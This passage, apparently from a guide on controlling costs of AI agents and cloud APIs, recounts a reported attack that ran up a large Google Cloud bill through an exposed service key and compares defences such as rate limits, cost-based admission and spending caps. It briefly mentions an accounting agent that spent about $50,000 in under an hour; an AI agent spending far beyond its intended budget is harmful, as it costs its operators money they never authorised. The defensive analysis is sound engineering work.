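A cloud provider's spending controls cover many services at once, but they can react too slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes how, in 2026, an attacker ran up a bill of A$25,673 (about US$18,400) overnight on the account of Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, despite the account's A$10 budget.

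Davies says the attacker found a public web service that he had forgotten about, which signed each request with a key stored inside it, so the attacker could use the key without stealing it. The attacker sent more than 60,000 modest requests, which cost less than A$0.43 each on average.

Two controls failed to stop the charges. The A$10 budget only triggered an alert, and by the time Davies received it, Google had already charged A$10,000 to his credit card. Another A$15,000 followed while he was talking to support. His account also had a spending cap of about US$1,400, but Google automatically moved the account to a higher tier during the attack, which raised the cap at least tenfold. Google appears to have since waived the bill.

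Spending can exceed even a fixed cap if the billing data is out of date. The accounting agent described earlier spent about $50,000 in under an hour. If its charges had taken 15 minutes to reach the billing system, it would have spent at least another $12,500 after reaching a cap. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping their own running total and reserving the price of each call before sending it.

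### Which defence stops which pattern

The table assumes that operators choose sensible limits and apply them to every call.

| Defence | One oversized call | Many modest tool calls | Many users' agents at once | Long background job | Padding or loops that raise the model bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parameter cap** | Yes, if it covers the right parameter | No | No | Only if it limits the job's size | No |
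| **Rate limit** | No | Slows them down | Only with a cap for all users | No | Slows down loops |
| **Cost-based admission** | Yes, if the estimate is good | Yes, with a running total | Only with a shared total | Yes, if the estimate covers the whole job | Only if it also counts model tokens |
| **Timeout and concurrency limit** | Shortens it | Limits how many run at once | Only with a shared limit | Only if they apply to the job itself | No |
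| **Separate pools** | Protects other users | Protects other users if the calls go to a separate pool | Protects ordinary requests from large ones | Protects other users | No |
| **Four session limits** | No | Yes, within one session | No | No | Yes |
| **Bounded Autonomy** | Only through its tool timeout | Partly, with up to 400 calls per task | No | No | Yes |
| **Provider's spending cap** | Often too late | Limits the bill, with a delay | Limits the bill, with a delay | Often too late | Limits the bill, with a delay |
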